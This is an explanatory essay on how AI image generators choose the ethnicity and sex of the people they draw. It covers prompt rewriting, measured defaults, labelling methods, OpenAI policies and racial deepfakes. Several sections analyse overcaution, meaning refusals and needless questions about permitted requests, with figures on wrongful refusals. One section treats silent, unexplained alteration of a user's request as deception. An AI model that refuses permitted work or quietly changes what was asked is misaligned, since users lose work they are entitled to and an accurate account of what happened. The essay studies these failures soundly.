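# Ethnicity and sex in AI-generated images: explicit requests and inference from context

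## How a short prompt becomes a picture of a particular person

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, the Nano Banana models in Google's Gemini, Midjourney, and the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, which include several models that anyone can download and run. People use these systems for advertisements, lesson slides, news illustrations and personal entertainment, and many of their prompts are for pictures of people.

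A novelist can write "a nurse came in" without deciding whether the nurse is a man or a woman, but a photorealistic picture of a nurse usually shows a face with an apparent age, sex and skin colour. The system supplies any of these details that the prompt leaves out. A picture can obscure them, for example by showing a figure in deep shadow. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that some pictures of sadness showed silhouettes too vague to label reliably. But someone who asks for a picture of a nurse usually wants to see the nurse clearly.

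An *explicit request* names the ethnicity, skin colour or sex of someone in the picture, either in a new prompt ("a Black surgeon") or in an edit ("make the surgeon a woman"). An *underspecified prompt* calls for a person but leaves at least one of these attributes open, as "a nurse at work" does. A prompt can be both, as "a female data engineer" specifies sex but not ethnicity. A *contextual cue* is a word or detail, such as a job, place, period or sports league, that affects who is likely to appear without naming an attribute. Some cues determine an attribute, as a women's league does for the sex of its players, but most only change the probabilities. For example, "nurse" makes a woman more likely but doesn't rule anyone out. The *default* is what a system draws, over many tries, when the prompt leaves an attribute open. If "a nurse at work" produces 97 women in a hundred pictures, the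 default for that prompt is 97% women.

### From the chat window to the finished picture

Suppose a user types "a nurse at work" into ChatGPT. The prompt first goes to a chat model, the language model that also answers ordinary questions. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this model can decide when and how to make an image, using the conversation and any uploaded pictures as well as the latest message. If the user has been writing a story about a nurse called Miguel, the image can therefore show a man even though the latest prompt doesn't mention one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) notes that personalisation settings can have a similar effect. The chat model can also decline to start the image tool.

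The next step is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or changes the user's words before the image model receives them. In OpenAI's example, a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf comes out with the added detail that both animals are "cute and friendly". Similarly, "a nurse at work" could become "a nurse in blue scrubs checks her patient's chart", where "her" specifies a woman. For *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues had a language model expand bare job titles into longer prompts, and the results included words such as "his", "woman" and "late 40s". A company can also use rewriting deliberately to vary the people shown, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes.

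Products differ in how much of this rewriting a user can see or control. Google turns it on by default for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 and lets developers turn it off, but Google's *Use prompt rewriter* notes that the rewritten prompt is returned only when the original has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft's version of DALL·E 3, which the company retired in March 2026, did not let users turn rewriting off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* adds that the rewriting varied from run to run, so running one prompt a hundred times could amount to running a hundred different prompts.

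In some systems, a language model turns the prompt directly into numbers that steer the drawing, without writing a new sentence first. It follows a standing instruction from the developer, called the system prompt. Park and colleagues translated those numbers back into text and found gendered words where the user's prompt had none. The attributes in the text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, so the two are linked, but loosely. When they removed the system prompt from one such system, Qwen-Image, its average skew fell only from 0.902 to 0.890, on a scale where 0 means that all groups appear equally often. Most of the skew must therefore come from either the language model's own associations or the image model.

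The image model draws the picture. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. An autoregressive model, such as the one OpenAI put into ChatGPT in March 2025, builds the picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes word by word. Each run involves chance, so the same prompt for a nurse produces a different nurse each time. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open using associations between words and pictures in its training data. Filtering that data can introduce bias. OpenAI found that broad filters against sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and it narrowed the filters partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. Even when a prompt specifies a person's ethnicity or sex, the image model may not follow it.

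OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety checks before and after the image is generated. A language model checks the request before it leaves the chat, then a separate safety model checks the text and any uploaded image. The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. These checks can block a request or a picture, but they don't change how the nurse looks. They will rarely block a prompt as harmless as the nurse prompt. On realistic prompts, OpenAI's March 2025 system wrongly refused fewer than 1% of permissible requests, compared with about 14% on prompts based on testers' attempts to probe the limits.

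### One picture and a hundred

We can learn almost nothing about what a system draws by default from a single picture of a female nurse, because it could come from a system that draws women half the time or from one that draws only women. Researchers therefore measure the default over many images, leaving the relevant word out of the prompt and counting what appears. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) does this for 27 systems.

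The results can be lopsided in ways that show only across many pictures. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) ran four near-synonyms 400 times each on an OpenAI model and a Google model, using the versions current in January 2026. The share of men was as follows.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
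| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The two models hardly differed on ethnicity, and software classed about 96% of the faces as White. "A person" and "someone" mean much the same to an English speaker, but in the OpenAI model one wording produced mostly men and the other mostly women. Defaults therefore depend on both the system and the wording of the prompt.

The number of pictures a study needs depends on the claim it makes. If a system draws women with probability *p*, the share of women in *n* pictures will fall within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* 95% of the time. When *p* is near 0.5, this margin is 31 percentage points for 10 pictures, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400.

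The same arithmetic applies to published results. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, had each of five systems draw ten nurses from a plain prompt, and four of the five drew only women. Each of those four results is weak evidence on its own, because a system that drew women 88% of the time would still produce ten out of ten on more than one try in four. The combined result of forty out of forty is harder to attribute to luck, since at the same 88% it would occur less than once in a hundred tries. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that the share of men pictured in a job varies by 10 to 13 points, on average, between five wordings of the prompt. With only twenty pictures per wording, chance alone can produce a spread of up to 11 points, so much of this variation may be noise. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Balestrio's gap of 72 points between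 "a human being" and "someone".

The same model can produce mostly men in one study and mostly women in another, even for similar prompts. Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, asked DALL·E 3 a hundred times for the face of a hospital's chief executive, and every image showed a man. Raza and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for a chief executive in an office, and seven of their ten images showed women. Chance cannot explain the difference, but the prompts were worded differently. One team also used ChatGPT and the other used the developer interface, so the step that rewrites the prompt may have differed too.

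Totals over many prompts also don't show how much the results vary for any one prompt. When OpenAI tested its March 2025 system on prompts for individuals ("a doctor", "a happy person"), 21% of the people drawn were women, but only 46% of the prompts produced both sexes in twenty tries. For the other prompts, all twenty pictures showed the same sex, so a teacher who needs six pictures of doctors could get six men or six women. OpenAI also measured the mixture with Shannon entropy, which runs from 0 for a single sex to 1 for an even split. If every prompt had produced a 79:21 mix, the score would have been about 0.74. The reported score was 0.27, which means that sex varied mostly between prompts rather than within them.

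### Who labels the pictures

Researchers must label images before they can count them, and they do this in three ways. The oldest is to have people assign the labels. Gisselbaek and colleagues had two reviewers independently label 1,200 portraits of hospital executives by sex, ethnicity and age. A third person then checked for disagreements, and the team resolved each one by discussion.

The team measured agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the share of pictures on which two raters agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers disagreed about sex on one of the 1,200 pictures, giving a kappa of 0.998. They disagreed about ethnicity on 176 pictures, almost 15%, giving a kappa of 0.670. Kappa for age was lower still, at 0.605.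 The kappa for ethnicity is well below the 85% raw agreement because about three-quarters of the faces ended up labelled White, so two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree more than half the time.

Claims about sex in these studies are more reliable than claims about ethnicity, and claims about small ethnic groups are the least reliable. Raza and colleagues' raters agreed more closely on sex (kappa 0.82) than on ethnicity (0.74). That study used three ethnic labels (Asian, Black and White) and left Latino and Middle Eastern faces out of its totals. Gisselbaek's team had too few non-White faces to analyse each group separately, so it merged them into one category. Neither study can show, for example, whether a system underrepresents Latino nurses.

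The second option is software. Balestrio used DeepFace, which assigns a sex, an ethnic category and an age to each face. It applies the same criteria to all 3,200 pictures, but face classifiers have a record of being less accurate for some groups than others. A 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which Balestrio cites, found that commercial programs could mistake the sex of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Balestrio measured skin colour separately, from the pixels, after correcting for lighting. For the prompt "a person", the Google model's faces were more than 1.6 steps darker on a ten-step scale than the OpenAI model's, although DeepFace put nearly all the faces from both models in the same ethnic category. Blusher may account for some of the difference, because make-up changes the measurement and the Google model drew mostly women, often with visible make-up.

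The newest method is to have a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, label the people shown in each picture. Park and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.2, then compared labels across models. GPT-4o agreed with Llama 82% of the time and with a third model, InternVL3, 91%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they are not directly comparable with the kappas above. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

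The nurse in the picture is invented and has no ethnicity or sex beyond appearance, so a study can record only a *perceived attribute*, the ethnicity or sex that a viewer or a classifier reads from the image. A high kappa means that two viewers read the picture alike, but viewers from another country might read it differently. Relying on perception also complicates comparisons with real populations, since a census usually asks people to describe themselves. Gisselbaek and colleagues could compare their portraits with real executives only by sex, using figures that earlier researchers had compiled from pronouns. They found no published figures for ethnicity.

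### Two questions

When a prompt names an ethnicity, skin colour or sex, should the system draw a person who matches without questioning the request? When the prompt names none of these, how far may the system rely on the setting to choose who appears?

Always varying the people does not settle the second question, because some prompts contain a cue that fixes the answer. The founding fathers of the United States were White men, and OpenAI uses that phrase to test whether its systems wrongly introduce variety. Google's Gemini became notorious for this error in 2024. An instruction to vary can also fail where variety would be welcome. When Raza and colleagues added one to their nurse prompt, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from drawing only White women to drawing only Black women.

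The opposite rule, never to vary the attributes a prompt leaves unspecified, would leave them all to the model's default. A company that followed this rule would still be deciding who appears, because the default isn't neutral. At the same date, the prompt "a person" produced a woman 99% of the time in Google's model and a man 64% of the time in OpenAI's. No user had asked for either, and neither matches the human population.

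## The case for drawing the person the user asked for

A theatre director asks for a Black Founding Father for a stage production, a shop owner asks for a white family for a greeting card, and a novelist asks for an all-female fire crew. The case for simply drawing what each of them named rests on four claims:

1. The user knows what the picture is for, and the system usually doesn't.
2. Naming a group is not an insult to it.
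3. Questions and lectures burden ordinary users and imply that they are up to something.
4. A picture of a person has to show somebody, so if the user doesn't choose the attribute, someone or something else will.

Under the policy in its March 2025 addendum on image generation, OpenAI expects the model to follow the attributes a user specifies, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". The arguments for following the user's request vary in strength, and none covers every request.

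### Who knows what the picture is for

"A Black Founding Father" could serve a casting pitch, a satirical cartoon, an alternative-history novel or a lesson on whom the founders excluded. The system receives the same words each time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes the general point: a model can go only on what it observes in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the output. (The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave.)

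Someone who wants a picture in order to deceive or demean also knows what it is for. The user's knowledge of the purpose is therefore a reason to defer only when the purpose is harmless, and the system often can't tell whether it is.

Asking users why they want a picture wouldn't help much, because a user with a bad purpose can answer "it's for a play". The question would mainly inconvenience honest users. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) applies similar reasoning to far more dangerous subjects. It tells the assistant never to ask about intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate the volume, and asking whether the user means to build the bomb counts as a violation. If the user volunteers that they are buying explosives, the assistant should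 refuse. OpenAI wrote this rule for illicit behaviour, so applying it to pictures of people is an inference, but it is hard to see why the assistant should question a user about a greeting card if it shouldn't question one about a bomb.

A user who knows what a picture is for can still be wrong about the facts. A teacher might want an accurate portrait for a history handout and mistakenly believe that one of the founders was Black. That mistake is a reason to add a sentence of information to the picture, but not to withhold the picture.

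### Naming a group is not an insult

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, published the essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) in the week the company launched its March 2025 image system. Jang explained that the model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". These refusals unintentionally implied that the traits were offensive in themselves, because users learned that they had broken a rule about harmful content when their request contained only a trait that many people have. Jang's team tried instead to ask whether its discomfort came from personal opinions and preferences or from a real prospect of harm.

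Jang's example is fairly hard because the request edits a person who is already in the picture and may be real. It also implies that ethnicity comes in degrees and that anyone can judge it from the eyes, and exaggerated eyes are a staple of anti-Asian caricature. A schoolchild could use the edit to mock a classmate, and an illustrator could use it to fix a portrait of a Korean character who came out looking European. Both might word the request the same way, although a caricature would usually be recognizable from the finished picture or the rest of the conversation. A request for "a Black surgeon" is much less difficult because the surgeon is invented and the prompt doesn't single out a feature to exaggerate.

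OpenAI's rules for text distinguish naming a group from demeaning or excluding it. The Model Spec forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, and gives the example of a user who wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn that says "No white people". The assistant should write the ad without the exclusion and tell the user it has left it out. If the ad says "No parents" instead, the assistant should write it as asked. The racial exclusion would turn away real people who need a room, while a picture of an all-female fire crew doesn't take a job from any man.

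Pictures can have the same effect as such an ad, for example if a landlord illustrates every listing with White tenants. But the exclusion comes from the listings as a whole, and a single prompt for a White couple in a kitchen doesn't reveal it.

### What questions and lectures cost

One needless question takes a few seconds to answer, but the total burden grows with the number of people who face it, and Jang argues that companies tend to undercount it. Broad restrictions feel safe to the people who write them, and nobody sees the pictures that were never made. Jang also objects to requiring people to justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. The Model Spec takes a similar position on lectures. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should write it, and opening with ethical questions for the user to consider is a violation.

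OpenAI's addendum gives a rough idea of how much wrongful refusals can rise when a system becomes stricter about requests that look like abuse. The company ran 1,266 prompts about violent, abusive or hateful images, drawn from the work of red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults. With only the automatic blocks on prompts and pictures, 8.6% of the results broke the rules and the system wrongly refused 8.3% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, rule-breaking results fell to 4.8%, but wrongful refusals rose to 20.5%. Ordinary users meet far fewer refusals, and the figures cover the whole category, not just requests that name a group.

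Questioning a request also implies suspicion. A system that draws a red-haired surgeon at once but asks why the user wants a Black one treats being Black as something that needs explaining. A system that draws "a Black family" but questions "a white family" has the same fault. A simple check is to swap the group and see whether the response changes. OpenAI uses this kind of check for decisions about people. Under its Model Spec, identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

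Some groups, but not others, have a long history of being caricatured in degrading ways, and what counts as a caricature differs from group to group. That is a good reason to look harder at content that could revive a caricature, but not to question a picture of a family sitting around a fireplace, whichever group the family belongs to.

### Somebody has to choose

If a system disregards the word "Black" or "white", the model's default or a company's policy determines the person's skin colour instead. Jang thinks AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI makes the broader point that a company whose models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would be deciding what is moral on a very large scale.

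Taken literally, this can't be right, because OpenAI is already an arbiter. It blocks some requests, sets defaults for others and has special rules for minors, and Jang's essay describes several of these practices. A more defensible version is that a company needs a better reason than disagreement to override what a user specified.

A company that uses a lottery is still making a choice, because it decides to hold the lottery and sets the odds, even though nobody picks the result. A lottery may be sensible for "a surgeon", where the user has expressed no preference, but it would discard the one detail that mattered to the director.

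Unobjectionable requests can also add up to a lopsided result. If most people who design greeting cards ask for White families, the cards on sale will be as skewed as if the image generator had a biased default. The argument for compliance doesn't solve this. But a system that overrode some requests to correct the total would have no basis for choosing which shop owner's cards to change. The publisher who decides on the whole range of cards is better placed to vary it.

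### How far OpenAI's policy reaches

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, such as the ban on hateful content, come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Defaults come last and serve as a best guess when nobody has expressed a preference. A user's request for a particular ethnicity or sex therefore overrides a default, but not a hard rule or a developer's instruction. For example, a company that built a poster-making app for schools could require mixed groups in every picture, which would override a pupil's request for an all-female crew. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions" to both developers and users, whose preferences can conflict.

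The founding-fathers test doesn't measure whether the model meets the expectation in the accompanying sentence about historical inaccuracy. The test's prompts all leave ethnicity and sex unstated, so a high score doesn't show how often the model draws a Black founder when a user asks for one.

The policy is also more than a year and a half old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, reported one successor in December 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* covered another, Images 2.0, in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe a December 2025 revision to the Model Spec that mostly concerned teenagers and an August 2026 revision that clarified, among other things, how to handle false premises. Neither summary mentions a change to how models treat attributes a user specifies in a picture.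 The guidance on false premises shouldn't affect the director's request, because the director has made no claim about what the founders looked like.

OpenAI may also have had less flattering reasons for loosening its rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 then placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on American companies to be "less woke". Jang's reasons could be sincere even if these pressures were real. A commercial motive doesn't weaken the argument for compliance, but a company that adopts a policy under pressure may drop it under opposite pressure.

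### Five ways to respond

A system that receives an explicit request has five basic options. The table applies them to the novelist's fire crew.

| Response | What the novelist receives | What the novelist can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | A crew of six women | Use the picture or revise it |
| Comply with a note | The same picture, and a line saying that it shows modern American uniforms | Correct the assumption if it is wrong |
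| Ask | A question in place of a picture | Answer it |
| Silently alter | Four women and two men, with no explanation | Guess what went wrong |
| Refuse | No picture | Reword the request or use another tool |

Silent alteration takes away more control than refusal does, though refusal looks like the harshest of these. A novelist whose request is refused knows that the system won't draw the crew and can go elsewhere. If the image instead comes back with two unexplained men, the novelist has no way of knowing that a rule exists and will naturally assume bad luck or one of the model's frequent errors. So the novelist rewords the prompt and tries again, and every new attempt passes through the same hidden step.

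The alteration is even harder to detect if it happens only some of the time. If a rewriting rule changes one picture in ten, a set of four will contain no altered picture about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Someone who generates hundreds of pictures with a script may not look closely enough to notice.

OpenAI's rules for text treat a similar unannounced substitution as deception. In one Model Spec example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment is a violation because it misleads the user about what happened. Refusing outright is also a violation, but only because it is unhelpful. In its guidance on confidential instructions, OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie of omission, but it lets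 an assistant quietly apply an instruction that a developer or OpenAI has explicitly marked as confidential.

Prompt rewriting need not alter a request in this sense. Changing "an all-female fire crew" to "six women in turnout gear beside a fire engine at dusk" fills in details that the novelist left open, while changing it to "a diverse fire crew" drops the requirement that every member be a woman. A user who can't see the rewritten text can't tell which happened. Showing it would disclose many alterations that are otherwise hidden.

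A note attached to an image is useful when it gives the user information they would want and might not notice, such as which meaning of a word the system assumed. "The real Founding Fathers were White" would be a useful note for the history teacher from earlier, but on a picture for a stage production it is a short lecture to a director who already knows this. OpenAI's guidance is that the assistant should briefly and respectfully point out a possible conflict with the user's wider goals, and then accept the user's decision.

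### When a question is worth asking

Some requests name an attribute but are still ambiguous. "Indian" can refer to someone from India or to a Native American. OpenAI's addendum gives "a stereotypical Indian person" as an example of a well-specified prompt, which shows how easy it is to overlook one of the meanings. "Asian" tends to suggest South Asian in Britain and East Asian in the United States. "White" can also describe clothing, so "white karate students" might mean White people or students in white uniforms.

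Under the Model Spec, the assistant should weigh the inconvenience of a wrong assumption against that of a question. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best reading is wrong, *L* the inconvenience to the user of a wrong picture and *q* the inconvenience of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when *pL* > *q*. If a wrong picture wastes a minute and a question takes ten seconds, the system should ask once the chance of error passes one in six. For "a Black surgeon" the chance of misreading is close to zero, so the system shouldn't ask. For "an Indian woman at a market" it may be well above one in six, unless the user has spent the conversation planning a trip to Rajasthan.

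Even then, it is often better for the system to proceed than to ask. In OpenAI's example for text, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. The assistant should answer for New York and mention that it can cover another Rochester. Stopping to ask which city the user means counts as a violation. An image system can likewise draw a woman from India and say that it read "Indian" that way, or draw one picture for each meaning. It makes sense to settle the meaning first when a misreading would waste a lot of work, as it would with two hundred pictures for a textbook.

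Conflicting instructions raise a similar problem. A prompt for an all-female fire crew whose captain is stroking his beard probably contains a mistake, and OpenAI tells the assistant to lean towards asking when a user seems to have made one and the next step could have serious consequences. If the instructions come in separate messages, the assistant usually doesn't need to ask. Someone who requests a bearded captain and later says "make the whole crew women" has changed their mind, and under the Model Spec the assistant should follow the later instruction.

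A request for an edit can be ambiguous even when every word in it is clear. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of four women and two men in firefighting gear and writes "make this an all-female crew". The system could remove the men, replace them with different people or redraw them as women. The men may be the user's colleagues, in which case the choice might matter a good deal. The system can ask which edit the user wants without questioning the user's motives.

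### Image systems that ask questions

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three prototypes built at Google DeepMind that ask such questions. They mainly target underspecified prompts, which the paper distinguishes from ambiguous ones, where the words have more than one meaning.

Each prototype turns the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things likely to appear in the picture, their attributes and how they relate, with a probability for each possibility and a score for how much it matters. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork.

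The simplest prototype decides what to ask by multiplying each item's importance by its Shannon entropy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the graph for "a surgeon" gives a 60% chance of a man and a 40% chance of a woman, and gives sex an importance of 0.8. The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97, so the score is about 0.78 and the system may well ask. If the user writes "a female surgeon", the probability of a woman becomes 1 and the entropy falls to zero. The score is then zero however important the attribute is, which rules out asking about something the user has already stated. Hahn and colleagues also state explicitly that a question should not collect information the system already has.

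The prototype sometimes broke the principle. It asked one user whether the picture should include a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. This can happen when the language model that builds the graph gives a stated item a probability below 100%. Asking about the cake was merely clumsy, but a user who had specified "Black" or "white" could easily take a similar question as an accusation.

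The team tested the prototypes by having a second language model play the user. This model had a target picture and a detailed description of it, but gave the prototype only a short prompt and then answered 15 questions. Another model scored how well the final picture matched the full description. The table compares the best prototype, which uses Imagen 3, with Imagen 3 working from the short prompt alone.

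| Set of target pictures | No questions | After 15 questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.775 | 2.6 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.662 | 1.8 |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.955 | 2.7 |

The paper's abstract reports scores at least twice as high, which slightly overstates the result for ImageInWords. The team tracked progress turn by turn on that dataset, and the scores for matching the description levelled off or fell after about ten questions.

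Human raters favored the prototypes less strongly than the automatic scores suggest. For each target, they ranked four pictures, one from each of the three prototypes and one that Imagen 3 made alone, without questions. Hahn and colleagues report that a prototype's picture came first more than 80% of the time, but chance alone would give 75%. When raters judged the accuracy of the content, the picture made without questions came first in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the set. On style, it came first in 3% to 16%.

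A simulated user never gets bored or takes offence, so these tests can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate. The team also surveyed 143 people who make AI images at least once a month. Of these, 83% were at least occasionally frustrated by having to rework prompts, and 60% by wrong assumptions. About 91% thought clarifying questions could help, including 31.5% who chose only "could help" rather than "likely" or "very likely". They were rating a proposed feature they had not used.

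This is better evidence for a narrower version of the claim that questions are a burden than against the claim itself. People welcome questions that help them get the picture they want, but they are likely to resent having to defend a detail they have already given. Hahn and colleagues tested only questions of the first kind.

### The three requests

The director who asks for a Black Founding Father should get the picture without a clarifying question or an added note. Colour-conscious casting of the founders is familiar from *Hamilton*, the 2015 musical in which Black actors played Washington and Jefferson. The system should draw the same picture if the prompt leaves out "for a stage production", because requiring those words would only teach people to add them. The most serious worry is that the picture will later circulate without its context and mislead someone about history. OpenAI attaches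 metadata that identifies its pictures as AI-made, which helps a little, but the metadata is easy to strip and doesn't explain the casting. The risk would justify action if the user showed signs of wanting to pass the picture off as a historical record. Without such signs it isn't reason enough to act, because the same reasoning would rule out most historical fiction.

OpenAI's March 2025 system drew White people 64% of the time when a prompt for a group left ethnicity open, so a shop owner who wrote only "a family" in the greeting card prompt might well have received a White family and faced no objection. A system that objected to "a white family" would penalise the user for stating openly what it often does by default. The phrase is also clear enough that the system needn't ask whether "white" refers to clothes, whereas "a family all in white" would describe their clothes.

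One restriction unrelated to ethnicity does apply to the card. At launch, OpenAI's 2025 system could draw photorealistic children from a text prompt but would not edit an uploaded photograph of a real child. The shop owner could request an invented White family with two children, but could not use the system to change the skin colour of the children in a neighbour's family photograph.

The novelist asked for a fire crew made up entirely of women, so a picture of five women and one man is wrong, even if it might look like a reasonable compromise because most firefighters are men. The prompt doesn't specify ethnicity, so the system can choose it as it would for any other crew. Readers also need to be able to see that the firefighters are women. They couldn't tell if all six wore helmets and breathing masks, so the system should leave the faces visible unless the novelist asks for masks.

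## When a request naming a group should be questioned or refused

Someone could ask for a Black surgeon with the bulging eyes and huge red lips of a minstrel poster. An image system has good reason to refuse because the picture would be mocking. The word "Black" isn't itself a reason, since it also appears in many requests that the system should simply draw. Fake evidence about a group, changes to a real person's apparent ethnicity and explicitly requested stereotypes raise similar problems, and there too a good reason to refuse has to come from something besides the group's name. The name can still help show that a request is mocking, because exaggerated lips mock a Black surgeon in a way that they wouldn't mock a Swedish one.

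### Demeaning caricature

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum lets users generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context, provided they don't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. If the same rule covered caricature, a museum could request a drawing of a minstrel show for an exhibition on racism. The drawing might show White performers blacking up in front of a mirror, so that visitors could see who was mocking whom. A request for the minstrel face alone is harder to justify. A teacher who wants one for a lesson can use a surviving poster, which is better evidence than an imitation, and so loses little if the request is refused.

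Sometimes nothing in a request shows that the image will be used to mock someone. A picture of a banana is harmless in a recipe but abusive when someone sends it to a Black footballer. OpenAI concedes that users may find ways to bully people that only the target would recognise. It relies on user reports for such cases, and no prompt filter could do much better.

Blocking a whole subject stops acceptable requests along with harmful ones. Some users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King. OpenAI then paused all depictions of King at his estate's request, according to a statement that AfroTech reproduced. The pause would also have stopped a teacher who wanted a respectful video of King's 1963 speech. Such a block is easier to defend for one man, whose estate asked for it, than for an ethnic group. Nobody has the standing to request a block on all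 images of Black people, and it would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

### Fake evidence about a group

In March 2024 the BBC's *Trump supporters target black voters with faked AI images* described dozens of fabricated pictures of Black Americans with Donald Trump. The BBC found no evidence directly linking the pictures to Trump's campaign. Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida with more than a million Facebook followers, attached one to an article about Black voters who supported Trump. The picture showed Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party, and several commenters seemed to believe it was real. Kaye told the BBC, "I'm not claiming it is accurate", and said that anyone whose vote depended on one Facebook photo was the problem.

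Another picture showed Trump on a porch with a group of Black men. It came from a satirical account and spread widely only after someone reposted it with a false caption saying that Trump had stopped his motorcade to meet them. When the BBC showed it to Douglas, a taxi driver in Atlanta, he took it for a real photograph and said it supported his view that Trump was on the side of the Black community.

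A second wave of fakes came during the US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. The shutdown threatened SNAP, the food benefit that about 42 million Americans receive. According to *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, by the health policy organisation KFF, the videos mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits, and several drew millions of views within days. KFF links them to the "welfare queen" stereotype of the 1980s. White people are the largest group of SNAP recipients.

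One of these videos appeared on TikTok on 28 October. In it, a woman tells a reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone that she sells $2,000 of her monthly benefits for cash. Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, found no such report on the station's website. On 31 October, Fox News presented a different fake as real, under a headline about recipients threatening to ransack stores. Black Enterprise's *Fake News! Fox News Falls For Racist AI Video Of Black Woman* (2025) reports that Fox News later revised the article and added an editor's note.

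A filter that blocked race words near political subjects would miss some fakes and stop some harmless pictures. A rule against deception would better separate the two.

| Request | Filter on race words | Rule against deception |
|---|---|---|
| A Black woman using her food benefits at a checkout, for a public information leaflet | Blocks | Allows |
| A cartoon of Donald Trump courting Black voters | Blocks | Allows |
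| A woman in a hair bonnet telling a Fox 5 reporter that she sells her food stamps | Allows | Blocks |
| A weeping Trump supporter on the local news after losing her benefits | Allows | Blocks |

The last row resembles a real case. The Root's *How This A.I. ‘Karen’ on SNAP Has The Internet In Shambles* describes a viral AI video of a Trump supporter who regrets her vote after losing her food benefits ("Karen" is slang for an entitled White woman). The target is a political group, but the trick is the same.

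OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) takes the second approach. It forbids users to defraud, scam or mislead people with OpenAI's image and video tools, or to hide the use of AI, and none of its rules depends on whether a prompt names an ethnic group. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 warns that greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing, and reports that the company now tests its filters against the harm a picture could really do instead of a list of categories.

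A rule against deception still can't catch everything at the moment the system makes the picture. The porch scene began as satire. One of the benefit videos dated from July and went viral again when the benefits came under threat, according to Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women Yelling*. In both cases, much of the deception came later, from people who shared the material. The generator can check for warning signs such as a real broadcaster's logo or a real politician at an invented event, but the rule also has to apply to whoever posts the result.

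### Changing a real person's apparent ethnicity

Riya Ulan, a model based in Malaysia, found that someone had taken her videos, put an AI-generated face with unnaturally dark skin over hers and posted them as the work of a different woman. According to *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*, a BBC report reprinted in The Namibian, one altered video drew more than 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, about 47 times as many as Ulan's original. Other videos on the account showed the same character in revealing clothes, and a chain of links led to paid pornography.

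Editing a real person's picture without their consent is wrong whatever ethnicity the edit gives them. OpenAI's image policy rightly forbids any edit to a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent. Joanne Jang's example of making someone's eyes look more Asian therefore depends first on whether the person in the photograph agreed. An actor who uploads a self-portrait to try out a role has consented, but the edit could still produce a demeaning caricature.

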